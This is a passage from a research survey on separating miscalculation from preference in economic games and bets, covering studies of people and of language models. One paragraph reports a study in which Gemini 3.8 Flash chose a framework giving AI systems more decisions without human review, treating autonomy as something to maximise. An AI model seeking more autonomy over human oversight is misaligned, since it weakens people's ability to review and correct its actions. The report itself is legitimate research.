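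Charness and colleagues offer two explanations for why the payoff table lowered employees' effort. It may have drawn attention to the numbers and away from the manager's kindness in offering a good wage, making employees less inclined to return it. Or it may have made clear that effort is worth less to a manager who pays more. An extra 0.1 of effort earns the manager 8 at a wage of 20 but only 4 at a wage of 60. The second explanation fits the fact that the table lowered effort mainly at high wages. The table probably didn't lower effort by correcting employees' arithmetic about their own earnings, because they had already practised the calculation and could see that effort was costly.

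In the worked example's terms, the first explanation is a fall in a, the weight on the other person's money. The second is a correction to R, the amount the other person is thought to gain, and only this would remove an error. Charness and colleagues did not run an experiment to separate the two explanations. They note that business students in another study were generous despite having a similar table, so the effect may depend on experience of real workplaces.

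Gürerk and Selten suggest that tables had opposite effects in the two experiments because their own game was symmetric. When all players have the same options, a table makes it easy to see that everyone gains if everyone holds back. In the gift-exchange game, a table may instead draw attention to the unequal earnings of manager and employee. The tables also differed. The one that made people more cooperative listed only the player's own profit, while the one that made them less generous listed both players' earnings. Showing everyone's payoffs therefore does not reliably make people kinder, although the games differ too much to isolate the effect of adding the other player's earnings.

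### Telling gamblers the expected value

Psychologists tried a simpler form of help with bets, which involve no other player. In *Effect of instruction in expected value on optimality of gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and Zink (1969) taught people about expected value, but this had little influence on how they gambled. The gamblers could have understood expected value and still rationally given it little weight, because it is a better guide to a long series of bets than to a single one.

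Suppose a bet gives an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100. Its expected value is a gain of 50 dollars, but someone who plays once has a 50 per cent chance of losing money. Someone who plays 100 times has less than a one in a thousand chance of ending up behind, so a cautious person can sensibly refuse the single bet and accept the series. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* lists Montgomery and Adelbratt (1982) among many studies in which people were more willing to accept bets with a positive expected value when they would play them repeatedly. A person who turns down a single good bet after hearing its expected value may therefore be expressing a dislike of risk, and one way to check is to offer the same bet many times.

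### Kindness or confusion

Economists who study public goods games have more often removed the reasons for kindness than a possible error, and then measured how much people still gave.

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, put people in groups of five and gave each person 60 tokens per round for ten rounds, changing the groups every round. A token earned its owner one cent if kept, and earned everyone in the group half a cent if contributed. In one condition, people received these earnings. In a second, Andreoni paid them by how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Contributing nothing was still the dominant strategy, but the five payments always added up to 4 dollars, so contributing could no longer make the group richer. In a third condition, people learned their rank but still received their ordinary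 earnings. Each condition had 40 participants.

| Payment | Told their rank | Average share of tokens contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | No | 44% |
| Own earnings | Yes | 23% |
| By rank | Yes | 13% |

Andreoni divided the giving between motives by counting how many people contributed anything at all. He attributed the giving that remained when people were paid by rank to confusion. More people gave when they knew their rank but received their ordinary earnings, and he attributed this extra giving to kindness. On average, confusion accounted for 33 per cent of the cooperative choices in the ordinary game and kindness for 43 per cent. The other 23 per cent disappeared when people learned their rank, and could have been either. Andreoni summarised this as about half kindness and half confusion. As people gained experience, confusion's share fell from 81 per cent in the first round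 to 14 per cent in the last.

Just telling people their rank nearly halved their contributions, though it didn't change what a contribution earned. Andreoni points out that knowing their rank could have helped people see the incentives or encouraged them to try to finish first. His method can also count kindness as confusion. One participant who was paid by rank played the dominant strategy for five rounds, then gave everything away to "give others a chance".

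In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), Houser and Kurzban had 20 students play an ordinary ten-round game in groups of four, with 50 tokens per round and a return of half a cent to each member for every token contributed. Another 32 students each played with three computers instead of other people. Before each decision, these students learned how much the computers would contribute in total and that nothing they did could change it. Contributing therefore cost them money and benefited no other player.

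The students contributed 52.8 per cent of their tokens when they played with people and 28.6 per cent when they played with computers. Houser and Kurzban divided the second figure by the first and attributed 54 per cent of the giving in the game with people to confusion. Contributions to the computer groups fell from 46 per cent in the first round to 14 per cent in the last, while contributions to the human groups fell only from 62 to 51 per cent. On this reading, people gave less over time because they understood the game better, and their kindness hardly declined.

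Both versions included a table showing what each member would receive from the common pool. Many students still gave to computers, so having the table did not ensure that they used it.

### The dispute over giving to computers

The figure of 54 per cent depends on the assumption that nobody has a good reason to give to a computer. Houser and Kurzban suggest that people may have wanted to save the experimenter money or avoid looking greedy, or may not have believed the instructions. These reasons would make the estimate of confusion too high. But the students who played with computers knew the others' contributions in advance, which may have made the game easier to understand and the estimate too low.

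Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do, and economists had interpreted this as a wish to do their fair share. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) found the same types of player when people played with computers. Matching a computer's contribution can't be fair to anyone, so at least some of this behaviour must have another cause.

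Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, varied the feedback that 616 people in Switzerland received while playing with other people. Some saw only their own earnings after each round, and others saw only what their group had contributed. Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points per round faster among those who saw their earnings. Anyone who fully understood the game could have calculated their earnings from the contributions without being shown them. The result suggests that part of the usual decline comes from people learning that giving costs them money. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) had concluded from their own experiments that confusion and learning could not explain all of the cooperation or its decline.

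Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, argued that better instructions remove most of the confusion. Their participants had to answer a quiz correctly before the game started. The researchers also asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the others had contributed 30 units, and no more than 4 per cent got it wrong. Wang and colleagues concluded that people give to other people because of social preferences, and suggested that people give to computers because they follow social norms.

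In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied that, after passing the quiz, 74 per cent of participants in one of Wang's two experiments failed a different question, on whether the contribution that earns a player the most depends on what the others contribute. The answer is no, because contributing nothing earns a player the most whatever the others contribute. Someone can therefore give the right answer for one set of contributions without seeing that it holds for all of them. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some people wrongly think their choice can influence the others within the same round.

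Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, added that Wang's participants still gave substantial amounts to computers, and that the study had no comparison group with ordinary instructions. They also cited evidence that people give less to computers when the instructions call contributions "donations" instead of "investments". So the amount of apparent confusion depends partly on wording. Wang and colleagues answered both letters and maintained that researchers should try to minimise confusion, not use it to explain cooperation.

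*Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports the closest human counterpart to telling a language model its best response. 93 students in Munich played in groups of three with 20 points per round. The instructions for 45 of them explained that contributing nothing always earns a player the most, that full contributions by everyone earn the group the most, and that people who give more than the others end up with less. These students contributed an average of 7.5 points over ten rounds, compared with 9.1 for those given ordinary instructions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

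The evidence does not fully support the study's conclusion that confusion is unlikely to explain cooperation. The experiment could reliably detect only a fall of at least about 3.4 points, more than a third of the usual contribution, so confusion could still have caused a smaller but important part of the giving. The explanation also may not have removed much confusion. Students answered 81 per cent of questions about the game correctly with it and 75 per cent without it, and the difference was not significant.

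Much of the giving in these games continues even when players have answered comprehension questions correctly and had the game explained to them, so confusion is unlikely to account for all of it. People also keep giving to computers, which makes it equally hard to treat every contribution as kindness. How much of the giving comes from each is uncertain, because playing with a computer may remove some motives and leave others, such as habit or a wish to look generous.

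### Applying these results to language models

The dispute about quizzes also applies to language models. To get perfect scores in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, models only had to find numbers in the prompt. It would be better to ask a model whether its highest-earning action depends on what the others do, and also what it should do in one particular case.

People in these experiments became less confused over ten rounds, and market players without tables partly caught up with those who had them. But a language model normally starts each game with no memory of earlier ones, so it can repeat the same mistake in every game. Within a repeated game, it can learn only from the history in its prompt. The best human comparison for a one-shot game is therefore the first round, when Andreoni found the most confusion.

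Fatigue may also explain some of the human results. Gürerk and Selten's sessions lasted two and a half hours on average, and a table may have helped people partly by sparing them a tedious calculation. A model doesn't get tired or bored, though a table could still save it the calculation when it has to answer without reasoning first.

The people in these experiments also played for real money, about 18 euros each in Gürerk and Selten's experiment. A person who gave away tokens went home with less, while a model usually loses only points in a prompt. The model's generosity is evidence of how it treats the stated payoffs, but may not show what it would do with a user's money.

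Computer opponents need the most care when the subject is a language model. A person who is told that the other players are computers knows that nobody benefits from a gift. A model often plays against another program anyway, and it may not believe a prompt that describes its opponents as people. An experimenter can instead tell the model that the other players' points go to nobody, and run both this version and the ordinary one with and without an outcome table. As in the worked example, where the others' return was cut, giving that stays the same when nobody benefits cannot come from concern for the other players.

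## Stating expected values in bets and bandit tasks

A bet against chance has no other player, so neither generosity nor a wrong guess about an opponent can explain an odd choice. The model may have miscalculated, it may dislike risk, or it may have failed to act on a correct calculation. Teaching people about expected value barely changed how they gambled, so it was unclear whether they couldn't apply it or chose not to. With a language model, an experimenter can supply the calculation line by line and see which line changes the choice.

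### A bet on prime numbers

A blog post, *Adding Facts and Watching LLMs Snap to Rationality*, describes an experiment of this kind. The model chooses between two bets on one roll of a fair die with 1,024 sides. Bet A pays 50 if the die lands on a prime number, and bet B pays an amount x if it doesn't. Of the numbers from 1 to 1,024, 172 are prime and 852 are not. The two bets are therefore equally good when

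(852 / 1024) × x = (172 / 1024) × 50

which gives x ≈ 10.09. Both bets then have an expected value of 8.40. A player who wants the highest average winnings should take A when B pays less than 10.09 and B when it pays more. The experimenter varied x to find the point at which each model switched. The prompt forbade any reasoning, so the model answered with a single letter.

A companion post, *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, shows how models did without help. A player who switches bets when B pays x is treating the probability of a prime as x / (50 + x). Claude Sonnet 4 kept choosing B, the bet more likely to win, until B paid only about 0.005, which implies a probability of roughly 1 in 10,000. The true figure is about 1 in 6. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 acted as if primes were more common than they are. Yet all the models estimated the probability fairly well when the prompt asked for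 it directly, again without reasoning, so they could produce a usable probability but did not use it well in the bet. GPT-4o's estimate, for example, was close to 0.144, and a player who used that number would switch at about 8.4.

The main experiment added information to the prompt one piece at a time: the probability of winning A, the probability of winning B, the expected value of A, the expected value of B, a reminder to compare the two, and finally the difference between them with the name of the better bet. Most models reached the right switching point once the prompt contained both expected values, before it named the better bet. Two models from Liquid AI reached it with less information, but not when the experimenter used a 653-sided die, so their early success may have depended on something about the number 1,024.

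The early facts serve as a rough control because they are also true numbers about the bet. Most models kept switching at the wrong point until the prompt also gave the result of the multiplication, so miscalculation is the likely cause. The experiment had only three runs per model, and its result applies only to immediate answers. When the prompt allowed reasoning, the models found the exact switching point without help.

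The prompt also told each model that it was a "perfectly rational gambler" whose sole objective was to maximise its expected winnings. Under that instruction, taking B at a payout of 0.005 is an error, whatever the model might otherwise prefer. The instruction also prevents the experiment from detecting attitudes to risk, because a risk-averse model that follows it will choose the same way as a risk-neutral one. To find out whether a model dislikes risk, an experimenter has to state the expected values without telling the model what to maximise.

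### Stated values at rising stakes

The closest scholarly study is *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In one experiment, a model chooses between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs, one 50 per cent below its expected value and the other 50 per cent above. The prompt states the expected value in dollars, asks for reasoning before the answer and sets no goal. The researchers vary the sure amount to find the model's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount it treats as equal to the gamble. A player who cares only about the average payoff has a certainty equivalent equal to the expected value, and a cautious player has a lower one.

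| Model | Certainty equivalent below expected value, $10 gamble | Same, $10 million gamble |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

At the highest stakes, Claude Sonnet 5 would give up an even chance of 5 or 15 million dollars for a sure 7.6 million. Two less capable models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 per cent of the expected value at every stake.

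Miscalculation is a poor explanation for this growing caution, since the prompt states the expected value and extra zeros don't make the comparison harder. But the experiment had no version without the stated value, so it shows only that models can stay cautious when given the value, not how much giving it reduced their caution. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be copying people, who also become more cautious as stakes rise, or that training has made them careful about weighty decisions.

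The declining value of extra money would not produce this pattern on its own. A player for whom every doubling of money is worth the same amount would accept 8.66 million dollars for the gamble on 5 or 15 million, and 8.66 dollars for a gamble on 5 or 15 dollars, both about 13 per cent below the expected value. The percentage would rise with the stakes if the player had savings that made the small gamble trivial, but the prompt doesn't mention any.

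Some of the apparent caution in older models may have been difficulty with the calculation. Mikaelson and colleagues also offered OpenAI models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and sure amounts of 5 to 15 tokens. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The sure amounts rose in whole tokens, so a model that takes the gamble over 9 tokens but not over 10 scores about 9.5, which counts as indifference to risk. Early models came closer to indifference when they reasoned first or saw all the sure amounts together. Both conditions make it easier to calculate and compare, as stating the expected values would.

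### Reasons to turn down the better bet

A model that has the right expected values and still refuses the better bet may be risk-averse, but it may also reject the assumption that expected value is what matters. In one of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, a manager of teachers' pensions chooses between a fund with a certain return of 6 per cent a year and one that returns either 12 or 2 per cent. Claude Opus 5 calculated that the risky fund had the higher average return, 7 per cent. It chose the certain one because the pension fund had fixed obligations to meet, so doing the calculation for it would not have changed its choice.

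In another scenario, models chose between two frameworks for how many decisions in every hundred an AI system should make without human review. The strict framework allowed 14, and the looser one allowed either 80 or 10 with equal probability. Claude Opus 5 calculated the looser framework's average as 45 but chose 14, explaining, "I don't think expected autonomy is the right thing to optimize here." Gemini 3.8 Flash treated autonomy as something to maximise and chose the looser framework even over a guaranteed 34. If a model doesn't want more autonomy, its refusal of the higher average is little evidence of its attitude to risk.

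Mikaelson and colleagues also analysed 13,538 written answers in which older and newer models chose the option with the lower expected value. Most of the models stated an expected value in at least 93 per cent of these answers, and it was rarely wrong. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 at 62 per cent, GPT-4o at 52 and Llama 3.3 at 31. Older models more often gave the details of the scenario more weight than the numbers, while newer ones tended to go straight to the expected values. The analysis relied on two other language models to classify the answers, and a model's written reasons may not be what caused its choice. Even so, an inability to calculate the expected value explains few of these choices.

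The model may also be choosing for someone else. In the token gamble, five of nine models were more cautious for a human than for themselves. Kimi K3 had a certainty equivalent of 9.60 tokens when it played for itself and 7.76 when it played for a person. A model that expects people to dislike risk could play more cautiously for a person without disliking risk itself.

The prompt's wording and layout also affect the model's choices. In some scenarios, most of the variation came from adding a sentence that told the model its goal was to maximise the quantity at stake. This suggests that the instruction in the prime-number prompt may suppress caution. Swapping the order of the two options in the token gamble added no information, but it moved Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens. That is more than the model's apparent caution with its own tokens, which was only about 0.4. Its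 caution for a human was about 1.5 tokens, which is harder to attribute to the layout.

### Lotteries without risk

The economist Ryan Oprea devised a way to remove the risk from a lottery while keeping the calculation. Suppose 90 of 100 closed boxes each contain 25 dollars and the other ten are empty. In the ordinary lottery, the player receives the contents of one box chosen at random. In the version Oprea calls a mirror, the experimenter opens every box and pays the player the average, which is always 22.50 dollars. The mirror is worth exactly that amount to every player, even one who dislikes risk.

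Comparing the two prices separates caution from trouble with the calculation. If a model values the mirror at 20 dollars and the lottery at 19, risk can't explain why the mirror's price is 2.50 dollars too low. Only the one-dollar difference between the two prices is evidence of caution. An experimenter could then state the expected value in both versions. If the mirror's price rose to 22.50 dollars and the lottery's only to 21.50, the remaining one-dollar difference would be better evidence that the model dislikes risk, because the model would have shown that it could use the stated value.

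*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) describes an experiment in which Oprea gave people both lotteries and mirrors. With lotteries, people tend to pay too much for an unlikely gain and too little for a likely one, and they do the reverse with losses. Prospect theory, an influential psychological account of risky choice, attributes this pattern to how people weigh probabilities and losses. Oprea's participants showed the same pattern with mirrors, and he concluded that it comes at least partly from people simplifying a complicated problem. Banki and colleagues objected that participants may have mistaken the mirrors for the lotteries they were used to.

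Horton and his co-authors repeated the experiment with five language models, using 19 probabilities and both gains and losses. In some prompts, they also told the model that it was "very bad at math", average at math, or a mathematical genius. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku strongly overvalued and undervalued both lotteries and mirrors in the same pattern as people. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model mostly gave the expected value for both, except when the prompt said they were very bad at math. No model showed the human pattern in lotteries without also showing it in mirrors.

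Horton and colleagues use models as stand-ins for people and see some support for Oprea in these results. The results give little reason to infer that the models themselves have a taste for risk from how they priced ordinary lotteries, because they gave the same prices when there was no risk. The answers from models told that they were bad at maths are weaker evidence that the models had real difficulty with the calculation. A model can work out the average and still give a wrong price because the prompt asked it to play someone who would get it wrong.

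Banki's objection also applies to models, since descriptions of ordinary lotteries are common in their training text. Horton and colleagues doubt that familiarity explains the whole pattern. The pattern grew stronger as the stated ability fell, and they found no published result like it that a model could copy. An experimenter could check more directly by asking the model how much the mirror will pay before asking how much the mirror is worth.

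### Whether models have a settled attitude to risk

Giving both options the same expected value can also isolate attitude to risk. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) includes 10,000 pairs of lotteries with equal expected values but different spreads. A player who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either lottery. If the prompt also stated that the expected values were equal, a model that kept choosing the narrower spread would be showing either caution or a habit of picking whatever looks safer, and mirrors could help to distinguish the two.

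Some studies of risk attitude forbid models from calculating expected values. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, fitted prospect theory's formulas to the choices of seven models. They let two of them, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reason in writing but not calculate expected values. Most of the reliable fits indicated risk aversion, but for these two models the result may describe how they choose without the most useful figure. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, the formulas predicted the choices too poorly for the fitted preferences to mean much.

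In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) separated judgement from preference without stating any expected values. They had six models and 100 people steer a drone, prioritise patients and invest money. In each task, the player first rated how risky the situation was and then chose how boldly to act. Comparing the two helps distinguish a model that underrates a risk from one that rates it as high and still accepts it. Five of the six models ranked in the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest model with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

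This is some evidence that models differ in their attitudes to risk and not just in their calculations. However, the model supplies both the rating and the action, so a model that tends to choose cautiously could also rate situations as more dangerous to match. Its caution would then look like a difference in judgement.

### Bandit tasks and the upper confidence bound

In the bets so far, the prompt gives the chances or enough information to work them out. In a bandit task, the player has to learn them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. Each round, the player picks one of several options, often called arms, each with its own unknown average reward. Choosing the option that has given the highest average reward so far is called exploiting, and trying one that might turn out better is called exploring. A player who never explores can keep choosing a poor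 option indefinitely.

The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, handles this trade-off by giving each option a score:

score = average reward so far + α√(log t / N)

Here t is the number of rounds played, N is the number of times the player has tried this option, and α sets how much weight exploration gets. The player tries every option once and then always picks the one with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player learns about an option. Suppose after 20 rounds a player has pressed a red button 15 times and a blue one 5 times, and α is 1.

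| Button | Times tried | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 15 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| Blue | 5 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.17 |

The rule picks blue, although red has paid more on average and a greedy player would pick it. The UCB score is therefore not an expected value for the next round, and in the last round the greedy choice is the better guess. A prompt that listed only the average rewards would give correct figures, but like the best-response calculator that reduced collusion in market games, it could steer the model towards a choice that is good for one round but worse over the whole game.

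In *EVOLVE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this calculation had to be done for the models. They gave four models the history of play in one of three forms. The raw history listed every choice and reward. The summary gave each option's average reward and the number of times the model had tried it. The ready-made values gave each option's average and bonus, so the model only had to add the two numbers and pick the option with the largest total.

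The task had 16 versions, each with 5 or 20 options and each run 30 times. The table shows win rates, meaning how often one combination of model and method earned significantly more than another.

| History given to the model | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 7.6% | 10.5% | 27.7% | 45.5% |
| Summary | 10.5% | 5.3% | 34.8% | 60.0% |
| Ready-made values | 4.9% | 4.1% | 32.2% | 59.6% |

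The UCB rule won 90.6 per cent of its comparisons. The two larger models did better when the history was condensed into averages, but adding the ready-made bonus brought no further improvement. The two smallest models did worse with ready-made values than with the raw history. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the effect depended on the number of options. Compared with the raw history, the ready-made values raised its win rate from 21.9 to 37.9 per cent with 20 options and lowered it from 33.6 to 26.6 per cent with five.

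The help made much more difference when the calculation was harder. In a second task, the models recommended films to users with different tastes, so the value of each film depended on the user and calculating the bonus required matrix algebra. Giving the models ready-made values raised the win rate from 0 to 46.4 per cent for Flash and from 7.1 to 64.3 per cent for Pro. Much of their poor play with the raw history therefore came from a calculation they could not do.

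Even so, the models did not fully use the values they received. Over 1,000 rounds of the simpler task, which had yes-or-no rewards, Flash picked the best option 16.8 per cent of the time with ready-made values and 10.7 per cent with the summary. The UCB rule picked it 65.0 per cent of the time. A model like Flash can easily add two numbers, so most of the shortfall must come from something other than arithmetic.

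### Correct values and greedy choices

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* examined this shortfall by prompting Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB rule, compute the scores and act on them, over 64 games of 50 rounds. Even when its calculation gave the right option the highest score, the model picked that option only 21 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of these cases it picked the option with the highest score among those it had already tried, so the option it passed over must have been one it had never tried.

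Judged by the rule in the prompt, this is an execution failure, since the model applied that rule correctly up to the last step. A dislike of the unknown could produce the same choices, but the instruction didn't allow the model to act on one. When the researchers had the model try every option once at the start, it performed nearly as well as the UCB rule. It could choose sensibly among options it had tried, so doing more arithmetic for it would not have addressed the main problem.

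*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in small models that search scientific papers to answer questions. A model may correctly work out that the answer is probably in a different section, yet keep repeating the same search. The researchers trained models to draft a plan before acting in order to narrow this gap. Both studies used small or medium-sized models, and *LLMs are Greedy Agents* calls for tests on the leading systems.

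Greedy play is not always a failure, however. With 20 options and 50 rounds, Gemma 2 9B and 27B lost less reward than the UCB rule, which spends the first 20 rounds trying every option. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that models trained on bandit tasks earned more overall but were more likely to abandon the best option for good. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models often settled early on poor options when the prompt did not include a direct instruction to explore. A greedy choice may therefore be a reasonable response to a short game or the result of misunderstanding the task, and stated scores alone would not show which.

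In other cases, the model intends to explore but lacks the information to do it well. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) examined models that proposed batches of options to test. Reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their written reasoning, but on two of three measures, how much they intended to explore did not correlate with how much they did. With a tool that estimated uncertainty, the correlation became positive on all three. The study's term for this is an "intention-ability gap", because the models acted on their intentions once they had the uncertainty estimates. Gemma 2 27B had already computed its figures correctly, so the same tool would probably have helped it less.

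## Supplying beliefs about the opponent and best responses in repeated games

To find its best response in a game, a model needs a forecast of what the other player will do and a calculation of what each of its own actions would then earn. An experimenter can supply the forecast, the calculated payoffs or the best response itself. In a repeated game, the forecast usually comes from the history of play.

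The battle of the sexes, a coordination game, shows how the two inputs combine. Two players each choose J or F and earn points only if their choices match. One player earns more if both choose J, and the other if both choose F.

| | Other player chooses J | Other player chooses F |
|---|---|---|
| **Model chooses J** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Model chooses F** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Suppose the other player chose J in 3 of the last 10 rounds, so the model forecasts a 30 per cent chance of J. Choosing J then has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points and choosing F has 0.7 × 7 = 4.9, so F is the best response. J becomes the better choice once the chance that the other player chooses J exceeds 7/17, or about 41 per cent. A model that keeps choosing J may have forecast badly, miscalculated or failed to carry out its intended choice, or it may be trying to get the other player to switch to J.

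### Reading a forecast from inside the model

Sobotka and colleagues separated the forecast from the choice in three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated two-action games, a three-player version of a simple poker game, and The Chameleon, a party game in which three players share a secret word and try to expose a fourth who doesn't know it. In the two-action games, the opponent chose A with a fixed probability. The prompt listed every payoff and the history so far, but not this probability.

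The researchers used probes to find out what a model had worked out about its opponent. A probe is a simple formula that computes a prediction from the numbers inside the model as it finishes reading the prompt. The researchers fitted the formula to games in which they knew the opponent's true probabilities, then tested it on new games. Its forecasts were closer to the truth than the ones the models wrote when asked. A similar formula fitted directly to the history and payoffs did nearly as well, since a good forecast here is close to how often the opponent has played A. The probe is therefore weak evidence that the model holds a belief, but it shows that the information was available inside the model when it chose.

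Sobotka and colleagues then calculated what each model would have earned by always choosing the best response to the probe's forecast. This would have raised the expected payoff in about 95 per cent of games, but that figure includes even tiny gains. In the example above, a model that chose F with probability 0.9 would expect 4.71 points and could gain 0.19 by choosing F every time. The size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama 3.1 achieved only 34 per cent of the possible improvement over choosing at random, and best responses to the probe's forecast would have recovered 96 per cent of the remainder.

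Forecasting was therefore not the main problem. In many of these games the model didn't need a forecast, because the researchers drew every payoff at random, which gives a player with two actions a dominant strategy about half the time. In the sample prompt, for example, B earns the model 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent's move, and A earns 4.2 or 4.4.

GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, did much better. It answered without reasoning first. Best responses to its own stated forecasts would have raised its payoff in only 8.5 per cent of two-action games, but in 28.1 per cent of three-action games.

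### Writing the forecast into the prompt

Sobotka and colleagues also wrote the probe's forecast into the prompt. The models' choices changed considerably, but their payoffs did not consistently rise in any of the three types of game. If a model changes its choice after being given help, an experimenter therefore also has to check whether the new choice serves the model's stated aim better than the old one.

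One possible reason is that, even with a forecast, the models still had to weight and compare the payoffs without writing anything down. In the bet on prime numbers, too, most models improved only once the prompt gave the expected values. Adding each action's expected payoff to these prompts would show how much of the remaining problem is miscalculation.

A model sometimes played worse when the prompt gave more information about its opponent. In a related experiment, the prompt described two possible types of opponent. Llama chose the best response 94 per cent of the time when the prompt gave only the payoffs for each type, and less often when it also listed how likely each type was to choose each action. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the extra figures may have misdirected the model. But the task with only payoffs may have been easier, because the opponent in it played a Nash equilibrium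 strategy. If that strategy mixes two actions, both of the model's actions earn the same on average, and if it doesn't, the opponent repeats one action.

### A bias towards the letter A

The name of an action also affected Llama's choice, which no preference over points can explain. When the best response to the probe's forecast was called A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when the best response was called B. The bias toward A remained when the researchers listed B first, so it did not come from the order of the options.

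GPT-5.4 mini had a bias towards B, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, had little bias. Writing the forecast into the prompt weakened Llama's bias and made it more likely to choose the best response when that was B. Such help can therefore improve a model's choice by weakening its bias towards a letter, without correcting any calculation. An experimenter who doesn't assign the letters at random could mistake this improvement for a corrected miscalculation.

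### Asking for a prediction first

An experimenter can also ask the model to predict the opponent's move before it chooses. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-4 in the battle of the sexes, against a partner that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 adapted only when the prompt asked for a prediction first, and then began to alternate from the sixth round. The request added no facts about the game. Without this result, GPT-4's earlier choices might have looked like a firm preference for its own favourite option. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) separates the steps further by passing the predicted move to a fresh copy of the conversation, where the model then searches for the best response.

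A higher payoff after a prediction does not show that the prediction was good. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play 150 rounds of an inspection game. The model played an employee who could work or shirk, and a program played an employer who chose whether to inspect and adapted to the employee's habits. In the prediction-first version, the model predicted the employer's next move, and the best response to that move became the model's choice.

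| Model | Points per round, direct choice | Points per round, prediction first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No better than chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |

Predicting each move may have helped Gemini and DeepSeek mainly by stopping them from repeating one action, a pattern this employer could exploit. Accurate forecasts can't explain their gains, and across the study's groups, including a human one, players who switched actions more often earned more.

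### Leaving the best response to software

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studied a method called posterior-sampling best response. The player starts with a list of strategies the opponent might be using and updates the probability of each after every round. It then draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities and plays whatever does best against it over the rest of the game.

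Acting on a single draw can lower the expected payoff of a player who is unsure of the opponent's strategy. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the expected loss is at most the chance that two independent draws would differ. For a player who gives one strategy a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, this limit is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. It falls towards zero as the player becomes more certain. Kang proves that players who use this method eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if each player's list includes the opponent's true strategy and certain other conditions hold.

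In Kang's experiments, copies of Qwen 3.5 27B played each other for at least 200 rounds in five games. In one method, the model only named the opponent's likely strategy from a list. Software then simulated the possible replies and chose the one that earned the most. Kang compared this with asking the model for a move directly and with asking it for a prediction before its move.

In one experiment, the prompts for all three methods described a cooperative strategy and encouraged the model to expect it from the opponent. In rounds 190 to 200, posterior-sampling players followed the cooperative path at least 99.5 per cent of the time in every game. Players using the other two methods never did. When the models had to learn the payoffs from noisy results, the rates were 73 to 79 per cent with posterior sampling and 0 to 15 per cent with the other methods.

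The prisoner's dilemma shows why a correct prediction of the next move was not enough. In Kang's version, mutual cooperation earns 3 points each and mutual defection earns 0. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator loses 5. If the model predicts that the opponent will cooperate next, its best response for that round is to defect. But the opponent described in the prompt punishes this by defecting for three rounds. Compared with continued mutual cooperation, the model earns 2 points more in the first round and at least 3 points less in each of the next three.

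A model can therefore correctly forecast the next move and calculate the best reply, yet still lose points over the whole game, much as people with a best-response calculator colluded less in market games. Its defection is not necessarily evidence of selfishness, because a selfish player who planned ahead would cooperate. The posterior-sampling players' cooperation also does not show that Qwen cares about its partner, because the software chose each action to maximise the player's own points.

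### Telling the model what the opponent will do

Few repeated-game experiments appear to tell a model which action is its best response, and none of those above does. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, came close by telling models the opponent's actual next move.

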